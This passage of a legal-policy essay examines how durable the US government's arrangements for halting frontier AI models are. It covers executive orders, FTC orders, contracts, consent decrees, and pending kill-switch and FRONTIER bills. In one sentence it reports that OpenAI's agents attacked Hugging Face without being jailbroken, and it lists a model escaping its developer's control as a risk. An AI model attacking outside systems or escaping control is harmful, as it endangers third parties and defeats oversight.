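Negotiators also need some privacy. A developer may describe its weaknesses more frankly if its rivals cannot read the transcript, and officials may suggest a compromise they would not defend in public. This argument is strongest for drafts and offers made during the talks. It is weaker once the two sides agree, because the result then affects customers and competitors. Antitrust law accommodates both interests by letting the parties negotiate privately and then requiring them to publish the proposed decree for comment.

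Congress has dealt with a similar problem in foreign affairs. Since 1972, the State Department has had to send Congress the text of international agreements that the president makes without a Senate vote. Secret agreements go to committees in confidence. In 2022, Congress extended the duty to important non-binding agreements with other governments. No comparable law requires the Commerce Department to send Congress its agreement with an AI developer.

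## How long a negotiated standard lasts

Customers and rivals who can read an agreement still need to know whether both sides will keep it. The terms on which Fable 5 returned have no end date, but Commerce can drop them whenever it decides circumstances have changed. A negotiated intervention standard could also fail because a new president takes office, officials change their view of the firm, the firm withdraws, a court removes its legal basis, or a developer builds a model the drafters did not foresee.

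### A new administration

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest AI models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need anyone's consent, and the next president could revoke Executive Order 14409, and with it the voluntary testing process, just as quickly.

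The testing agreements developers signed under Biden had less legal force than his executive order on AI but lasted longer. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), the agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made with the Commerce Department in May 2026 were based on Biden-era ones, which the Trump administration had renegotiated. The testing continued under new terms because both sides still wanted it.

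Formal orders are also vulnerable. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool, with giving its customers the means to deceive people. Given a few words, the tool could write a product review full of details the user had never supplied. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commission issued a final order barring it from selling any service for writing reviews. Such orders normally last 20 years.

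In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan that called for a review of the FTC's earlier actions, as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises. On December 22, 2025, the commission set the Rytr order aside, saying that the original complaint had not established a violation of the law and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case in 2024, was by then chairman.

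The commission can use the same power to make an order stricter. In May 2023, under a chair appointed by Biden, it proposed tightening Facebook's 2020 order, and Facebook's parent company fought the proposal in court. After an election, the FTC could therefore release a developer from a signed order or impose harsher terms.

### New officials and new relations

A standard can also change without an election. Lutnick's opinion of Anthropic improved between June and September 2026, and his successor might not share it. The successor would have the power to reimpose the controls, with no published test for when to use it. Officials who took part in the June talks may remember how good the repair had to be, but the government will lose that knowledge when they leave unless someone wrote it down.

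Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The new committee chairs can hold hearings on Anthropic's terms and issue subpoenas, though the change in control will not change the terms. The Center for American Progress had already urged the next Congress to investigate the June controls if the current one would not.

### What the government owes for a broken promise

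A developer might try to protect itself by getting the government's promise in a contract. The leading case on such promises is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which arose from the savings bank crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings banks were insolvent, and the federal insurance fund could not afford to pay all their depositors, so regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones.

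The buyer took on debts larger than the failed bank's assets. In return, regulators let it treat the gap as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the capital banks had to hold. Glendale Federal, for example, took over a Florida bank with a gap of $734 million, and regulators let it write this off over 40 years.

In 1989 Congress passed a law that largely ended this treatment. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the case because they no longer had enough capital, and the third, Glendale, survived by raising more from investors. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In the main opinion, Justice Souter read the contracts as a promise that the government would bear the cost if a change in the law took the special treatment away, not as a promise that Congress would leave the law alone.

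*Winstar* protects a firm's money but not the rule it bargained for. The 1989 law continued to apply to all three banks, and none got its special treatment back. The money also came slowly. A court awarded Glendale $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court threw out that award and in 2004 upheld a smaller one of $381 million.

Suppose Commerce promised in a contract not to halt a model for any jailbreak rated below CJS-4, the top level of Anthropic's draft severity scale, and then halted one for a CJS-2 jailbreak. The developer might recover part of its losses years later, but the model would stay offline in the meantime. To recover anything, the developer would have to prove that the official who signed had authority to make the promise and that the contract put this risk on the government. Lutnick's June letter would not help Anthropic prove this, because he expressly kept the power to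 reimpose the controls.

Damages would still influence officials. If each day of a shutdown could cost the Treasury $20 million, officials would have a reason to test a jailbreak before acting on it. They might also hesitate when the danger was real, so the contract could exclude damages for any shutdown that government testers later found justified.

### When a judge can change a decree

A consent decree lets a developer seek more than money, because a judge can order the government to follow the rule. But either side can ask the judge to change the decree, and *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) sets the test for changing decrees that govern how public bodies operate.

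In 1979, officials in Boston agreed to build a jail with one inmate in each cell. The number of inmates then grew faster than they had forecast, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The trial judge refused, relying partly on a 1932 antitrust case that required proof of a "grievous wrong" before a court would change a decree. The Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test with two steps:

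1. The side that wants the change must show a significant change in the facts or the law. New facts can be enough if they make compliance substantially harder, make the decree unworkable, or mean that enforcing it would harm the public interest.
2. The proposed change must be suitably tailored to the new circumstances. The judge should solve the problem that has arisen and leave the rest of the bargain alone.

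A party usually cannot reopen a decree because of a development it anticipated when it signed. This rule would cause trouble for an AI decree, because everyone who signs one expects more capable models within months. If Commerce asked for a lower threshold because models had become better at hacking, the developer could reply that officials had expected this. The drafters could avoid the argument by listing the developments that would reopen the decree, such as a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help.

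A new administration does not meet the *Rufo* test merely by preferring a different policy. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), however, the Supreme Court warned that long-running decrees can bind officials to their predecessors' choices, and told judges to be flexible about ending decrees once officials have cured the original violation. The test also gives the public little protection if both sides want to end the decree. A developer and a friendly administration could jointly ask the judge to drop the duty to report jailbreaks, and nobody in the courtroom would have a reason to object.

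### Firms that leave, courts that intervene and models nobody foresaw

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026 without needing anyone's permission. In November it adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Parekh reports that Amodei calls this and the company's other new steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could abandon its June promises too, but the Commerce Department could then reimpose the export controls.

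How long those promises last therefore depends partly on the legal threat behind them. If a court ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, Commerce would lose its main means of enforcing them, though Anthropic might keep them anyway to protect its reputation and its government work. Such a ruling is unlikely soon because Congress left little room for challenges to export controls.

A broader licensing scheme without a new statute would be easier to challenge in court. Mark and Scher argue that such a scheme would require new legislation under the major questions doctrine, which holds that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

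The June terms also ran into an unforeseen problem within a month of the settlement, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no outside user had jailbroken them. A trigger based on jailbreak severity would not have covered the incident, even if Commerce had agreed on one with every developer.

| Instrument | New administration or officials | Firm walks away | Unforeseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
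| Letter and promises, as in June | Officials can change the terms at will | Commerce can reimpose controls | Officials decide whether the terms apply |
| Executive order | The president can revoke it in a day | The order does not bind the firm | The president can amend it quickly |
| FTC consent order | New commissioners can reopen it | Civil penalties | The commission can reopen it |
| Contract | The government can break it but may owe damages | Penalties set in the contract | The two sides must renegotiate |
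| Consent decree | It survives unless a judge changes it | Contempt of court | A judge can change it if the parties did not anticipate the problem |
| Statute | It survives until Congress changes it | Penalties set by law | Congress must amend it, unless an agency can update the details |

A court can undo any of these instruments, though a statute that clearly grants the power is the hardest to challenge on the ground that officials exceeded their authority.

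An administration can make even a statute ineffective by not enforcing it. Within days of the Supreme Court's ruling on the TikTok law in January 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he extended the delay several times that year while he arranged a deal. If Congress wants limits on halting orders to last under an administration unwilling to enforce them, it has to let developers enforce those limits in court.

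### Three proposals for a statute

Two of the main bills in the House of Representatives date from July 23, 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The FRONTIER Act comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and its original co-sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a separate bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The third proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for a law but includes no bill text.

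| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm, or a system able to cause it (accounts differ) | No trigger for a halt among the reported duties | A dangerous capability without matching safety and security |
| Evidence | Incident reports and forensic records | Independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports | Tests by the government or licensed evaluators, and outside evaluators inside the companies |
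| Decider | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | None reported for a halt | A qualified agency, through a defined process |
| Measure | Slow, suspend or shut down the system | Transparency and auditing duties | Block a release or a training run |
| Restoration | No stated test | No stated test | Safeguards that match the capability, by implication |

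#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Of the two bills, only the Kill Switch Act is designed mainly around shutdowns. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it partly as a response to events in June, when Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill would require developers to maintain the technical means to slow or stop their systems. The government would match its response to the severity of the incident, with a complete shutdown as the last step.

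It is less clear when officials could use the power. Lieu's office says it covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says it applies when a deployed model causes such harm. Under the first version, officials could have acted against Fable 5 if they believed that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos-level hacking, but under the second they would have had to wait until the model caused catastrophic harm.

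A developer that defied an emergency shutdown order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, which may be too little to deter the largest companies. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could come out ahead by staying online and paying the fine, unless a court ordered it to stop. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a shutdown would disrupt businesses that depend on the model. A graduated response would reduce that disruption, but businesses would also need to know how a halted model could return to service.

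#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give officials more information for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. None of these is a rule for halting a model, so Commerce could still act under its export powers with no clearer threshold than it had in June.

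The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI, including California's. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" so that states could go further (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A single national standard is easier for developers to follow, but if Congress sets it too low, states could not require more.

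#### Amodei's outline

Amodei proposes the broadest power, which would let an agency block a model's release, or stop its developer from training it, if the model's capabilities reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh compares this to a licence to train, since the agency could act even without an imminent danger. Amodei's outline also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. It asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic objected to much the same kind of decision-making in June.

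The outline leaves the hardest parts open: the thresholds, what counts as a matching safeguard, and the deadlines for the agency's decisions. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei about state laws and legal liability but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

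#### Anthropic's leaked draft

Six weeks before the outline, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft's trigger was much narrower than the outline's. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

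The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed online under this rule, because Amazon's report fell far short of proving that a billion-dollar attack was imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised the draft for making dangerous models harder to stop and for being too rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft put the company's earlier policy framework into legislative language and left out newer ideas. Cimino also promised to revise the section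 on state laws. His explanation accounts for some of the difference between the draft and the November outline. But if Congress had passed the draft quickly, it would have fixed in law a test that Anthropic's chief executive soon wanted to go well beyond.

#### Whether a new law would replace the old powers

The leaked draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. This would have protected developers from a repeat of June, but it would also have stopped officials from using other laws against a danger Congress had overlooked. A new statute without such a clause would let the government choose whichever law had the fewest limits.

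As a middle course, the Center for American Progress would apply disclosure, court review and possible congressional override to any order restricting an AI model, "regardless of the authority used". Officials could still use the export law in an emergency, but their orders would face the same checks. The override would be the weakest of the three protections. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can overturn such an order only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

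#### Where the bills stand

Neither House bill had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any unfinished bill lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing their own comprehensive bill. It would need either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

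### When a standard should change

Developers are more likely to invest in meeting a standard if it is durable. Suppose a safeguard costs $240 million and saves a developer $20 million for each month the standard stays in force. If there is a 10% chance each month that officials will abandon the standard, it will last ten months on average and the safeguard will save $200 million, less than it costs. If the chance is 5%, the standard will last 20 months on average and the safeguard will save $400 million, so the developer will buy it.

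But a threshold can become outdated faster than that. Suppose Congress regulated any model trained with ten times as much computing power as today's largest, and the largest training run grew fourfold each year. Developers would reach the threshold in about 20 months. They might reach the dangerous capability it was meant to catch sooner, because better methods let them get the same performance from less computing power.

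A trigger based on capability, such as whether a model can write a working browser exploit, becomes too broad as cheap models gain the same ability and defenders fix the easy flaws. A trigger based on harm, such as $1 billion in damage, hardly ages, but officials may be unable to prove the danger until it is too late. A law could therefore keep the general test of harm for years and let an agency update the technical thresholds every few months.

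A sunset clause ends a law or agreement on a fixed date unless someone renews it. It can force a debate that officials would prefer to avoid. The government had used part of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That part expired on June 1, 2015. Instead of renewing it unchanged, Congress passed a law the next day that ended the bulk collection.

A sunset clause can also remove a useful rule by accident. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorism, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Federal inspectors lost their authority to visit the plants.

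A sunset clause does little to limit the government if officials can keep the same rules in force under another law. When the main export control statute expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations going until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The 2018 Act, which Lutnick used against Anthropic, has no expiry date.

The effect of a sunset clause also depends on who gains when the rule expires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. After that, developers who wanted to keep a single national rule would have had to return to Congress and offer something for it. In a negotiated standard, officials would regain their full discretion by doing nothing if the limits on halting orders expired, while developers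 would gain from delay if the power to halt models expired.

A review clause keeps the rule in force while someone reconsiders it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The agency cannot change the definitions itself, so an outdated threshold remains until the legislature acts. A federal law could let the testing agency change the figures directly, after publishing its reasons and holding a short comment period.

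An agency may also miss its deadlines. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, and the agency has often been late. The Act lets citizens enforce the deadline in court, and environmental groups have sued to do so. A review clause for AI models would need a similar right to sue, open to developers who think a threshold has become too strict and to members of the public who think it too weak.
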